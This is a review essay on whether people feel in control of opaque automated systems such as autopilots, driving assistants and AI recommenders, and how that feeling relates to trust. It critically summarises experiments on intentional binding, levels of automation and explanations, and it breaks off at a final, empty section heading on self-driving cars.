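# Feeling in control of automated systems whose decisions cannot be seen, and how that feeling relates to trust

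## What it means to feel in control of a system and to trust it

People feel in control of an automated system when they experience its results as effects of their own actions. Psychologists call this experience the sense of agency, and they have studied it mostly with button presses and tones. Trust in machines has a separate research literature, much of it written by engineers. Both subjects are relevant to autopilots, social media feeds, recommenders and AI assistants because these systems are opaque, meaning that users see the output but not how the system arrived at it.

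In many large buildings, for example, a central computer sets the temperature, and the office thermostat shifts it by perhaps a degree Celsius in either direction. Some thermostats aren't connected to anything. An employee who turns the dial from 20 to 24 hears a fan start and feels warmer. Her actual control, meaning how much her input changes what the heating does, is close to zero, but she may feel considerable control. Her trust in the heating is separate from both. She may think it generally keeps the office comfortable, or suspect that the landlord set it to save money. Her reliance, meaning what she does with the system's output, can also differ from her trust. A colleague who completely distrusts the heating still depends on it all winter if the building forbids electric heaters.

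This raises the questions of whether people generally still feel in control of a system when they cannot see how it decides, and whether that feeling goes together with trust.

### The feeling and the judgement

*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) defines the sense of agency as the experience of controlling one's own body and the external environment. With computers, control over the environment matters most. Psychologists distinguish the feeling of agency, which is immediate and unreflective, from the judgement of agency, which a person makes when she considers afterwards whether she caused or controlled an event. Someone typing has the feeling as each letter appears, but makes a judgement only when a wrong word turns up and she wonders whether she or the autocorrect put it there.

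An example in *From Freedom From to Freedom To* helps to distinguish knowing that one acted from knowing what the action caused. A soldier in a firing squad knows at once whether he pulled the trigger. He has to infer whether he killed the prisoner, and he may never find out, since one of the rifles conventionally holds a blank. People are often in a similar position with opaque systems. They know that they moved the slider or typed the request, but they have to infer whether it made any difference.

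### Ratings and clocks

Researchers measure the judgement by asking people about it. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, had people press a key that set off a tone, then rate on a nine-point scale how confident they felt that their presses had produced it. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four household robots to 21 people and averaged their answers to six questions about each, on control, intention, predictability, free will, decision-making and responsibility. These measures are rather different. A person can be certain that her key press caused a tone and still feel that she had no say in anything, so "agency ratings" from two experiments may not be comparable. Participants may also guess what the experimenter hopes to hear and answer accordingly.

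Researchers have mostly measured the feeling of agency through people's perception of time. People tend to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they really were. Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported this in 2002, and it is now called intentional binding. Researchers have since used the size of the binding as an indirect measure of agency, assuming that the more strongly a person feels she did something, the shorter the gap will seem.

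The original method uses a Libet clock, a dial on a screen with one hand that turns once every 2.56 seconds. The participant presses a key when she likes, and a beep follows a quarter of a second later. She reports where the hand was when she pressed the key or, in other trials, when she heard the beep. In baseline trials, she presses the key and no beep follows, or a beep sounds without a press. Suppose she places the press 15 milliseconds later and the beep 40 milliseconds earlier than in the baseline trials. The two shifts add up to a binding of 55 milliseconds.

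Interval estimation is simpler because the participant just says how long the gap seemed. If the true gap is 500 milliseconds and she judges it as 420, her error is 420 − 500 = −80 milliseconds. Binding is the difference between her judgement and the one she makes in a comparison condition, such as when the experimenter pushes her finger down on the key. If she judges the same gap as 470 milliseconds in that condition, her binding is 50 milliseconds. If she judges it as 420 again, her binding is zero, and the error reflects only her sense of time. Some published studies have treated the error itself as binding. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, object that people often misjudge short intervals, in both directions, whether or not they did anything.

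Limerick and colleagues recommend binding for research on computer use because it works at the sub-second scale of clicks and taps, and because it measures degrees of agency, whereas a yes-or-no question gives only "me" or "not me". However, Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency and User Experience*, point out that the clock method needs single, discrete inputs and often more than 20 minutes of concentrated trials for each condition. It therefore can't be used while someone is browsing a feed.

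### Does binding measure agency?

The more serious problem is that binding may have little to do with agency. Early evidence suggested that the two were linked. When Haggard's group made people's fingers twitch with a magnetic pulse to the brain, the perceived gap grew longer. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (2024) describes this result and the doubts that came later. But a twitch caused by a magnetic pulse is unusual, and some binding remained in several experiments where a machine moved the person's finger.

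Probably the best-known challenge comes from Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*. In virtual reality, participants pressed a button themselves, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw the button go down by itself. A sound followed after a delay. The delay seemed just as short to people who watched the hand as to people who pressed, yet people reported more agency over their own presses. Suzuki's group concluded that binding reflects perceived causation, meaning that two events seem closer in time when people take one to have caused the other, whether or not they acted themselves. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, came to a similar view. Their participants judged the gap to be no shorter after a voluntary movement than after a passive one, though both seemed shorter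 than a gap that began with an external signal.

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), who use the measure, replied in *Intentional binding*. They rebuilt the virtual button and ran three experiments with 26 people in each. The true gaps averaged 467 milliseconds. In all three experiments, people judged the gaps to be shorter after their own presses than after presses they watched: 271 milliseconds against 335 in the first, 315 against 351 in the second, and 378 against 410 in the third. Acting oneself therefore did add something, but Wiesing and Zimmermann could not explain why their result differed from Suzuki's. They had suspected that people in the earlier experiment drifted towards middling guesses, but their own data did not support this. They tentatively suggested that the hand-tracking equipment was responsible.

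Most of this evidence fits a middle position, in which perceived causation accounts for much of the effect and one's own action adds to it. In *The developmental profile of temporal binding* (2020), an experiment with participants from about six years old to adulthood, people judged delays as shorter when they watched the experimenter cause the outcome than when nothing caused it, and shorter still when they caused it themselves. But even that modest addition does not appear reliably. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which, at delays of 400 and 600 milliseconds, the perceived delay shrank more for passive movements than for active ones. The paper interprets this as showing that participants had no implicit sense of agency. But the active movements were voluntary, so it seems at least as likely that the measure failed.

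Even if binding tracks some low-level feeling, it may not predict what people would say about their control. Dewey and Knoblich tested 78 people and found strong binding on average, but its correlations with ratings of control from the same task ran from only 0.08 to 0.17, and none was statistically significant. They acknowledge that it may have been too obvious who had caused the tones. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024) also reports no relation between binding and scores on a general agency questionnaire, in patients or in healthy people. *Beyond the “urge to move”* (2014), a review in favour of the method, claims only that binding goes with judged control in some cases.

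Bergström and colleagues asked whether an interface with more binding also gives a better experience, which is the question that matters for design. They first measured binding in 21 people who tapped their own forearm, tapped a touchpad or pressed a key. Binding was about 96 milliseconds for the forearm, 54 for the key and 41 for the touchpad. Then 42 other people used the same three inputs to shoot at flying saucers in a simple game, and rated their control on three questions. The forearm scored higher than the touchpad on all three, as expected from the binding results. It did not score higher than the key on any of them, and the key scored higher on "degree of control" despite producing far less binding.

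The likely reason is that people played better with the key. They hit 96% of the targets with it and 92% with the forearm, and participants with higher hit rates tended to rate their degree of control higher. Bergström and colleagues read this as a real link between binding and experienced control that performance can mask. They may be right, but the evidence is thin, because nobody measured binding in the 42 people who gave the ratings, and the agreement is only that one pair of inputs came out in the same order on both measures. A safer conclusion is that people who were doing well said they had more control, so researchers who want to know what users feel about a system should ask them and also track how well they are doing at the time.

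### Why people feel control they lack

People sometimes feel control that they do not have, as would be expected if success alone can raise the feeling of control. There is a reasonable explanation of how this happens.

The feeling of control comes partly from movement. When people act, their brains predict what they will see, hear and feel, and compare the prediction with what they actually sense. A match produces a sense of agency and a mismatch weakens it. The comparison can go wrong in both directions. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Sato and Yasuda in which people felt they had produced an external event because it matched what they expected. In another experiment, by Farrer and colleagues, people moved a joystick and watched a cursor. Once the cursor strayed more than 50 degrees from their movement, they attributed its motion to someone else.

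People infer the rest from circumstances, such as whether the effect came promptly, whether it comes every time, and who else they believe might have been responsible. Limerick and colleagues favour an account in which the brain weighs all these cues by how reliable each one is. Some cues come before the result. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, cite work in which people felt more agency the more options they had to choose from. All of these cues can be present when the person has no control. If a fan starts a second after someone turns a dial, the timing is strong evidence of control by these standards, even if the fan was about to start anyway. A slider that does nothing can seem to work for the same reason.

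Pagliari and colleagues describe a game in which players steered a dot that responded with a delay, which made the task very hard. In one version the computer carried out every command, while in the other it silently ignored the wrong ones. Players of the second version felt more agency, even though the computer was overriding some of their commands.

In the 1970s, the American psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion of control, the belief that one influences an outcome more than one does. In one of her experiments, people who had picked their own lottery tickets were less willing than people given tickets at random to swap them for tickets with better odds. Langer thought that features which normally go with skill, such as choice, competition and familiarity, lead people to treat a game of chance as a game of skill. Suzanne Thompson and colleagues later proposed a simpler explanation,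 that people judge they have control when they intended the outcome and can see a connection between it and what they did. That would explain the results of a laboratory task in which people pressed buttons to try to light up a sign marked "Score". Their estimates of their control were unrelated to how much they had, and rose with how often the sign lit up.

Instructions also affect how much control people feel. In a virtual elevator, students who were wrongly told they were in control felt as much control as students who really were. People who have a great deal of control, however, often underestimate it. Felt control is therefore a poor gauge of actual control. Pagliari and colleagues note that illusions of control are common when people use automated systems and may even be useful, since an operator who feels involved keeps paying attention. They grant that deliberately creating such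 illusions raises ethical questions.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The standard account of trust in machines comes from *Trust in Automation* (2004), by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See. They treat trust as an attitude in which a person expects a system to help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. The word hardly applies if nothing is at stake or if she can check every result without effort. Trust therefore matters most with opaque systems. Lee and See write in their summary that it guides reliance when the automation is too complex to understand fully in practice.

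Trustworthiness is how well a system does what its users need. Trust is a user's attitude towards the system and reliance is her behaviour, and either can be greater or less than the system's trustworthiness justifies. Lee and See call it misuse when people rely on automation in ways that violate the assumptions under which it works, and disuse when they reject automation that could have helped them. They add that reliance is often a matter of degree. For example, a driver may follow a navigation system on the motorway, second-guess it in town and switch it off near home.

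Trust is calibrated when it matches how well a system performs, on individual answers as well as on average. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is correct 70% of the time. A user who follows it on a random 70% of questions and does the opposite on the rest has matched her reliance to its average accuracy, but she will be correct only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, less often than if she had always followed it. To do better than the system, she has to tell its good answers from its bad ones, which requires either her own knowledge of the subject or some view of how the system reached each answer. If the system is opaque, she has only her own knowledge to use.

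Answers to a trust questionnaire can differ from actual behaviour because trust is only one influence on reliance. People follow systems they distrust because checking takes time or they have no alternative, and they ignore systems they trust when they already know the answer. Researchers also usually ask about trust once, at the end, about the system as a whole, but observe reliance choice by choice. A single obvious error can therefore lower the trust rating even if the user had accepted every suggestion for half an hour.

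How trust relates to the feeling of control is not settled. Pagliari and colleagues propose that explaining how a system decides raises the user's sense of agency, which in turn makes the system more acceptable to her. On that view, people who feel more in control should also have more confidence in the system. But trust can also substitute for control. Yang and colleagues found that people wanted more control over a household robot when the stakes were high, such as when it prepares a snack for a child with allergies, and that their willingness to let an outside operator steer it depended on whether they trusted the operator. A passenger who trusts the pilot has no wish to hold the controls. If he trusted the pilot less, he might keep reaching for them and feel more in control as a result.

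## The autopilot: how the feeling of control changes as a machine takes over

Pilots rarely hand over all their flying to an autopilot at once. They may choose a heading and let the machine hold it, or press a button to confirm one the machine proposes. Engineers call these arrangements levels of automation. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a scale of ten levels, from full human control to a computer acting alone, for operating undersea equipment remotely. The car industry has a similar scale with six levels, from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car drives itself on every road.

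*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver only clears obstacles and signs off on important actions. An observer can watch the agent or switch it off, but can't redirect it. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of AI agents, adopts these levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

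In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) disputes the suggestion in such scales that people lose control whenever a machine does more. He treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated but lets the surgeon make more precise cuts. Shneiderman's argument is about actual control. Experiments can test the separate question of whether people feel less in control as a machine takes over.

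### Avoiding another aircraft

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA who had no particular expertise in flying. Each participant watched a simulated aircraft follow a set route until another aircraft appeared in its path. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to engage it. A green light and a short sound confirmed that the command was engaged. A message showed whether the conflict was resolved 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds later.

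The computer always detected the other aircraft. The four levels differed in who carried out the remaining steps.

| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Enters the heading | Engages the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision | Computer | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision and implementation | Computer | Computer | Participant |
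| Full automatic control | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Everyone completed nine trials at each level. After every trial, they estimated how much time had passed between pressing the button and seeing the message. After each set of nine, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre.

With each increase in automation, people judged the delay to be longer and rated their own causal role lower. Berberian and colleagues interpret the longer estimates as weaker binding and therefore a weaker feeling of agency. Setting aside stable differences between people, the level of automation accounted for about 69% of the remaining variation in the time estimates and 79% in the ratings. The two measures were also closely related within each person, with longer estimates going with lower ratings (average correlation −0.84).

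Dewey and Knoblich found weak correlations, but they were asking whether people with more binding than others also gave higher ratings. Berberian's strong correlations compare each person only with herself, across four conditions. Suppose someone's average estimates were 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 seconds as automation increased, and her ratings were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The correlation would be −1, but so would the correlation between her estimates and the number of steps left for her to do. The strong correlations therefore show that both measures followed the level of automation, but not that they measure the same feeling.

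The ratings are also fairly easy to explain. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) warn in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that people who notice several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they feel equally in control in all of them. Berberian's participants almost certainly noticed the differences, and at full automation they had done nothing to cause the manoeuvre.

The time estimates are more informative. At the first three levels, people judged the same interval, from their own button press to the message, and it seemed longer when the computer had done more beforehand. At full automation there was no button press, so they judged the time from the green light instead. Timing a delay from a machine's signal rather than from one's own action could by itself lengthen the estimate.

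Automation made no reliable difference at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds. This is also puzzling, because binding experiments usually use delays at least that short, and several have found less binding as the delay grows. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a time window that depends on the task. They compare this to rats, which learn best to avoid a food when illness follows after a normal digestive delay. This explanation may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

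### What people lost at each level

The experiment can't show that people felt less in control because they couldn't see how the computer decided. When the computer took over choosing the heading, participants had less to decide and also less insight into why the aircraft turned as it did, and either change could have weakened their sense of agency. When the computer also entered the heading, its choice was no more opaque than before, but participants had less to do, and their sense of control fell again. Opacity therefore can't explain the whole decline, and it may explain none of it. Isolating its effect would require keeping participants' tasks the same and varying only what they can see of the computer's reasoning, as researchers have tried to do in later experiments on explanations.

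The third level resembles the approver role in Feng's scheme. The computer had chosen and entered the heading, and the participant only pressed the button. People still felt more in control than when they merely watched, which was reasonable because nothing happened until they pressed. But Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will become disengaged and rubber-stamp whatever an agent proposes. A confirmation button could preserve some of their feeling of control even after they stop checking what they confirm.

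People's sense of agency also depends on more than how many tasks a machine takes over. In their survey on household robots, Yang and colleagues found that involving a third party in programming or operating the robot lowered people's sense of agency more than letting the robot act autonomously did. None of these scales records whether a third party is involved.

### When help makes people feel more in control

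In some tasks, people feel more in control as the machine does more. *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) tested 17 students on the dot-steering game described earlier, in which the computer ignored wrong commands. When the dot responded after 400 or 700 milliseconds, students finished faster with the computer's help and felt more in control. When it responded after 100 milliseconds, the help changed neither their speed nor how in control they felt.

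Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, looked for the point at which this stops. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. The computer secretly reduced their error by a fixed percentage. At 90% automation, a cursor that should have been 100 pixels off target appeared 10 pixels off. People felt more in control at 33% automation than with no help. From 66% to 90%, their ratings did not differ reliably from those for unaided control. They felt less in control only at 95% and 100%, although they thought they were performing better than at lower levels.

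Ueda and colleagues suggest that people credit themselves with a good result until it differs too much from what they expected their own movements to produce. Participants in their experiment could easily take credit, because they did not know they were being helped and had to keep moving the joystick or the cursor would vanish. In the aircraft experiment, by contrast, the computer openly took over whole steps, so the 90% threshold is unlikely to apply to other machines.

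People can still feel in control when they know a machine is helping them. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people move a mouse to a target. Participants knew about the help, and binding persisted when the help was mild but dropped significantly when it was medium or high. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) told 24 people that a computer would often stop a moving circle regardless of when they pressed the brake key. On those trials, people still rated their control over stopping it at 5.8 out of 10. The rating rose slightly, to 6.1, if the circle flashed when they pressed the key, though the flash had nothing to do with stopping.

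### How reliability changes the feeling

A machine can also become more reliable while the user's tasks stay the same. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, analysed data from 34 people who had to avoid a cloud of moving dots by pressing a left or right arrow key. They chose the direction on half the trials and had to follow the computer's choice on the other half. The computer was right less often than the participants at low reliability, about as often at medium, and more often at high. On half the trials, it also displayed a confidence level. A sound followed each key press, and participants estimated the delay between the key press and the sound.

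Binding was strongest with the least reliable system. On average, people underestimated the delay by 159 milliseconds at low reliability, 146 at medium and 127 at high. Reliability made a difference only when the computer displayed its confidence, and the underestimates were then 184 milliseconds at low reliability and 121 at high. Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted stronger binding at low reliability, reasoning that people put more effort into a task when they know the machine makes mistakes, and that this effort strengthens their sense of agency.

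Acceptability moved the opposite way, with ratings of the system's usefulness rising from 45 at low reliability to 55 at medium and 67 at high. People were also most satisfied with the most reliable system, although the published satisfaction scores must contain an error, because the same trials average 50.5 when grouped by reliability but 57.5 when grouped by whether confidence was displayed.

Vantrepotte and colleagues did not ask participants how much control they felt, partly because the answers might have influenced the acceptability ratings, so their results do not show that people feel more in control of bad machines. When the computer displayed no confidence, binding was stronger if the computer chose (156 milliseconds) than if the participant did (121). If binding measures felt control, people felt more in control when they had to obey, which is hard to believe and contradicts the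 aircraft experiment. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that binding here reflects the effort people thought the task needed, which is plausible but would make binding a poor guide to whether they felt in control.

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, asked for ratings in two of their three experiments. Students inflated a balloon on a screen and earned a small sum with each pump. They could stop at any time and keep the money, but they lost it all if the balloon burst. In the first experiment, 55 students either pumped by hand or let the computer continue after the first pump. They took fewer risks with the computer. On balloons that did not burst, they stopped after an average of 14.8 pumps, compared with 17.0 by hand.

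In the second experiment, the computer did all the pumping for 43 students, and only the way it started varied. At the highest level of automation, inflation began by itself. At the second level, the computer told students when to press and which key to use, and at the third it told them only which key. With no automation of the start, they pressed any key whenever they liked. From the highest level to the lowest, ratings of control rose from 3.8 to 4.1, 4.6 and 5.1 on a seven-point scale. The average number of pumps rose from 20.5 to 21.2 and 21.7 over the first three levels, and did not change reliably at the fourth. Students felt less in control with more automation even though they always decided when to stop, and only that decision, not how the pumping started, affected their winnings.

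The third experiment varied reliability, the chance that a warning would flash on the screen when the balloon reached roughly half its capacity. The chance was 20%, 50% or 80%, and the 51 students saw it before each balloon. As reliability increased, their ratings of control rose from 3.5 to 3.7 and then 3.9, and the average number of pumps rose from 32.5 to 34.6 and then 37.4. The effect on felt control was fairly small, but it appeared even though the keys did exactly the same thing at every level of reliability.

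Chen and Zhang conclude that automation affects risk-taking by changing people's sense of agency, entirely in the second experiment and partly in the third. The evidence for this is weak. Students rated their control of each balloon only after they had taken the risk, and the analysis pooled all the students' balloons as if they were unrelated. A simpler explanation for the third experiment is that students could use the warning to judge how long it was safe to wait. It came at 45% to 55% of the balloon's capacity, so if it flashed at the 30th pump, the balloon would burst between the 55th and the 67th. A student who knew this could safely wait for another 24 pumps. The number of burst balloons did not differ reliably between the levels, so the students seem to have used the information well.

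Chen and Zhang attribute the conflict with Vantrepotte's result to the type of error. Their system failed to give warnings, whereas they say Vantrepotte's gave false alarms. But Vantrepotte's computer chose between left and right, so its errors were wrong choices rather than false alarms. The results more likely conflict because Vantrepotte's group inferred people's sense of agency from time estimates, while Chen and Zhang asked people to rate it. Chen and Zhang's ratings are better evidence of what users themselves would report.

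A dependable machine can thus make people feel more in control without giving them more control. The feeling has some basis, since a good warning helps them get the result they want with the same keys. If reliability raises both felt control and people's opinion of a system, the two may rise together even if neither affects the other. A driver whose parking sensor has never failed may feel completely in command of her car and also trust the sensor. If it fails to beep one day, she can still brake as before, but she may be less ready to do so.

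## Announcing and explaining decisions: whether it gives back the feeling of control

In the aircraft experiment by Berberian and colleagues, people felt less in control with each step the computer took over. Two of the researchers, Bruno Berberian and Patrick Haggard, later helped test a remedy in which the machine keeps the same tasks but announces what it is about to do to the person supervising it. The announcement gives her no more authority over the machine, so if she feels more in control, the information must be the reason, either directly or by helping her perform better.

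### Announcing the next move

Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018), in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, ran two experiments in which people supervised simulated aircraft. In one display from this work, reproduced by Pagliari and colleagues, the word "AVOID" appeared with an arrow, and a mark on a large white circle showed the direction the system had selected. Participants accepted the system more readily and performed better with such messages. Pagliari and colleagues report that participants also felt more in control.

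This is probably because the message supplies the prediction people normally get from their own movements. Someone who only watches has nothing to compare the aircraft's turn with unless an arrow has already shown her where it will go.

A message may also help if it comes before the result is known. Pagliari and colleagues cite experiments in which people pressed a key after a cue flashed too briefly for them to notice. People felt more control when the cue matched the key they pressed. In a later version by Sidarus and colleagues, the match mattered only when the key press had an unexpected effect. This is mildly encouraging for announcements, since automated systems often surprise the people who supervise them.

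However, advance information can make people feel agency over things they did not do. In an experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, which Pagliari's group also describes, people felt more agency over an action carried out by someone hidden from view if they had first heard instructions for it. A supervisor who reads "AVOID" just before the aircraft turns may similarly feel agency over the turn.

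It is also unclear how directly Le Goff's messages increased the feeling of control. Participants did better at the task with the messages, and people who do well at a task tend to feel in control of it. Greater acceptance is also not the same as greater trust. The acceptance scale that Pagliari and colleagues describe measures how useful and satisfying people find a system. A supervisor could find the system useful and satisfying but still doubt that it would choose the right direction in an emergency.

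### Showing how sure the computer is

Le Goff used messages to tell people what the system would do, while Vantrepotte's group told them how confident it was. *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022) used an obstacle avoidance task similar to the one in the group's later experiment on reliability. In both experiments, people could not always choose the direction freely. In the 2022 experiment, the computer either displayed its confidence in each direction from 0 to 100, such as 80 for left and 20 for right, or displayed nothing.

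With the display, people had a stronger sense of agency, as measured by binding. They were also more confident in the decision, performed better, and rated the system as more acceptable. But binding was also stronger when people were not free to choose, which the researchers attribute to a lighter mental load when the decision is already made. They found the same odd result in 2023, so binding in this task may not reflect how much control people feel.

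The published averages from 2023 also suggest that the benefit of the display depends on how reliable the computer is. Seeing the computer's confidence made people underestimate the delay by about 50 milliseconds more with the least reliable computer, but by about 12 milliseconds less with the most reliable one. The display therefore strengthened binding when the computer was often wrong, which is when people most need to know how sure it is, but not when it was usually right.

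A confidence score explains rather little. "Left 80, right 20" shows that the computer rated left well above right, but not why. Pagliari and colleagues liken the score to a counterfactual explanation because it includes a figure for the option the computer rejected. But a counterfactual explanation normally states what would have had to be different for people to get another result.

### Explaining a car's actions and its goals

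Pagliari and colleagues propose explaining a machine's decisions in terms of its intentions, which they divide into three levels following the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie. A distal intention is an abstract or long-term goal, such as getting to work on time. A proximal intention fits that goal to the present situation, such as overtaking the lorry ahead. A motor intention specifies the movements themselves. Pagliari and colleagues class Le Goff's messages as proximal, and in 2022 they called for experiments on distal messages.

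The 2026 preprint *Aligning Minds and Machines* reports such an experiment in a simulated self-driving car. Participants either controlled the action themselves or had an AI system assisting them. The system gave a proximal explanation, a distal one, both combined, or none. For a left turn, the proximal explanation might be "Turning left at the next junction" and the distal one "Avoiding the traffic jam ahead".

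People reported less control when the AI system was assisting them. Explanations restored some of it, and the combined explanation worked best. Suppose people rated their control at 80 out of 100 when they acted themselves, 50 with an unexplained AI system and 60 with an explained one. The explanation would have restored a third of the lost control. In the doctoral thesis *Aligning Minds and Machines*, which has the same main title as the preprint, Houdoyer (2026) also concludes that explanations can partly restore the sense of agency.

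An earlier conference poster, *Sense of Agency in Human–AI Interaction* (Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues, 2023), found a similar pattern with an indirect measure. The study also used simulated autonomous driving, and the implicit sense of agency was highest when the system explained both its proximal and distal intentions.

The two kinds of explanation probably work best together because they answer different questions. "Turning left" prepares a passenger for the movement but doesn't tell her whether it will get her where she wants to go. "Avoiding the traffic jam" tells her the purpose, but the turn may still surprise her. People also seem to find it natural to think of cars as having purposes. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) reports a survey in which 54 people explained what self-driving cars did in 14 scenarios, often, as the title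 indicates, by giving the car a purpose. Alternatively, the combined explanation may work best simply because it contains more information.

Houdoyer also recorded people's brain activity and trained neural networks to predict from it how automated the driving was and how much the AI system explained. This could eventually let researchers monitor people's feeling of control without interrupting a drive to ask questions. But a network could identify whether someone had received an explanation from the effort of taking in the message, without detecting a feeling of control.

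### When the car does something else

Explanations restored less of the feeling of control when participants had declared an intention and the outcome did not match it. For example, a passenger might ask a car to take the bridge and then see the message "Turning left for the tunnel to avoid a queue on the bridge". She can predict the turn and knows the reason, but the message also makes it obvious that the car is not doing what she asked.

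Stating an intention may also matter because it makes the car's goal harder to adopt. A passenger who had expressed no preference could read the same message and feel that she had wanted the tunnel all along, but one who had just asked for the bridge couldn't do so as easily. If this is right, part of the feeling of control that explanations restore comes from people adopting as their own a decision they did not make.

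Other driving research also suggests that agreement matters. In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, when drivers slowed down to avoid a collision, an assistance system slowed the car faster. They drove more safely and kept their sense of agency. According to the paper, this was because the system's action matched what the driver intended, whereas driving assistance usually weakens the sense of agency by making the car depart too far from what the driver intended or predicted. These drivers did not need an explanation from the system because it was only adding to what they were already doing.

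The effect of a mismatch may also depend on how researchers measure agency. *Aligning Minds and Machines* reports that explanations strengthened "predictive integration" when participants were highly involved in the task. The term seems to refer to binding. If so, a passenger could show more binding after an explanation yet report feeling no more in control. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) found that the implicit and explicit measures moved in opposite directions.

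### Reasons for a recommendation

When an AI system recommends a decision, the user still formally makes it. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining the recommendation makes the decision feel more or less like the user's own. They gave 557 undergraduates, mostly business students, scenarios on topics such as hiring, budgets and suppliers, each with an AI recommendation. One group saw a brief statement of the recommendation, while the other also saw six to eight bullet points of reasoning.

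After each scenario, the students rated their agreement with seven statements on a five-point scale. The statements included "I would have control over the final outcome", "I would feel independent in making this choice" and "This decision reflects my values". Perceived autonomy averaged 3.73 with the detailed reasoning and 3.84 without it.

The effect is small. The gap of 0.11, divided by the spread of the scores, gives a standardised difference of d = −0.19. If one student were picked at random from each group, the one who had read the detailed reasoning would have the lower score about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Both averages were well above the middle of the scale. Margondai and colleagues call the effect robust, but the students rated ten scenarios and the results cover only six. The detailed reasoning lowered autonomy scores in all six, and the difference was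 statistically significant in two.

They found the reverse among students high in openness to experience, the personality trait that covers curiosity and imagination. These students averaged 3.95 with the detailed reasoning and 3.89 without it, while the others averaged 3.64 and 3.80. Margondai and colleagues suggest that curious people use the AI system's reasons to support their own thinking. But the gain of 0.06 points has a standard error of about 0.09, so it could easily be due to chance. The results do suggest that detailed reasons reduce autonomy less for curious students than for others. Even this is uncertain, because the researchers tested five traits and some differences would probably appear by chance.

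The differences by sex and age are weaker still. The reasoning lowered men's scores by 0.14 and women's by 0.06, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Margondai and colleagues say the effect disappeared among students aged 23 to 25, which they attribute to experience in making decisions. But the effect was 0.14 among the 35 students aged 26 or older, at least as large as among the youngest.

They offer three reasons why explanations might reduce autonomy. A list of good arguments may anchor people to the recommendation, so that departing from it feels difficult. It may make the AI system look like the expert and leave the student only to approve its conclusion. It may also make the decision seem too complicated for her to handle alone. The third reason would presumably matter more for complex decisions, but the reasoning lowered autonomy by 0.09 points in those and by 0.11 in routine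 ones. The other two reasons are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

The students may not have made any decisions. In the procedure that Margondai and colleagues describe, they read about the situation, looked at the recommendation and rated how they would feel, and several of the statements they rated used the word "would". Someone imagining a decision can easily notice that the arguments on the screen are not hers. If she really had to hire someone, she might reject half the arguments and feel that the choice was her own.

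### Predicting a machine or owning a decision

The business experiment and the driving experiments mostly measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. When a car is acting, an explanation helps the passenger predict what it will do, and she loses nothing by knowing more. When a manager has to choose a supplier and is given eight reasons for one candidate, she does less of the thinking herself. She can understand the recommendation better and still feel less responsible for the choice.

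The researchers' questions reflect this difference. The driving experiment asked people to rate their feeling of control, while several of Margondai's statements were about independence, responsibility and personal values. A passenger who knows every turn in advance could rate her feeling of control highly and still deny that the route reflected her values.

The two experiments are most alike when intention and outcome don't match. Participants who declared an intention had made a choice of their own, and explanations then helped them less. But the resemblance is only partial, because the reported results don't show that explanations made these participants feel less in control than no explanation would have.

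Vantrepotte's 2022 experiment is harder to reconcile with these findings. People chose the direction themselves in half of its conditions, and seeing the computer's confidence strengthened their sense of agency overall. One difference is that people shown a pair of numbers still have to do their own reasoning, much of which a page of arguments would give them. Another is that the experiment relied on binding, so nobody knows whose decision the participants would have said it was.

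A better test would use one task and ask both questions. In a driving simulator, some people could choose the route after seeing an AI recommendation, and others could have the car choose it. Both groups would get the same explanation. If prediction and ownership explain the conflicting results, a detailed explanation should make people feel more in control of a route the car chose, but make a route they chose themselves feel less like their own.

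### Trust in self-driving cars

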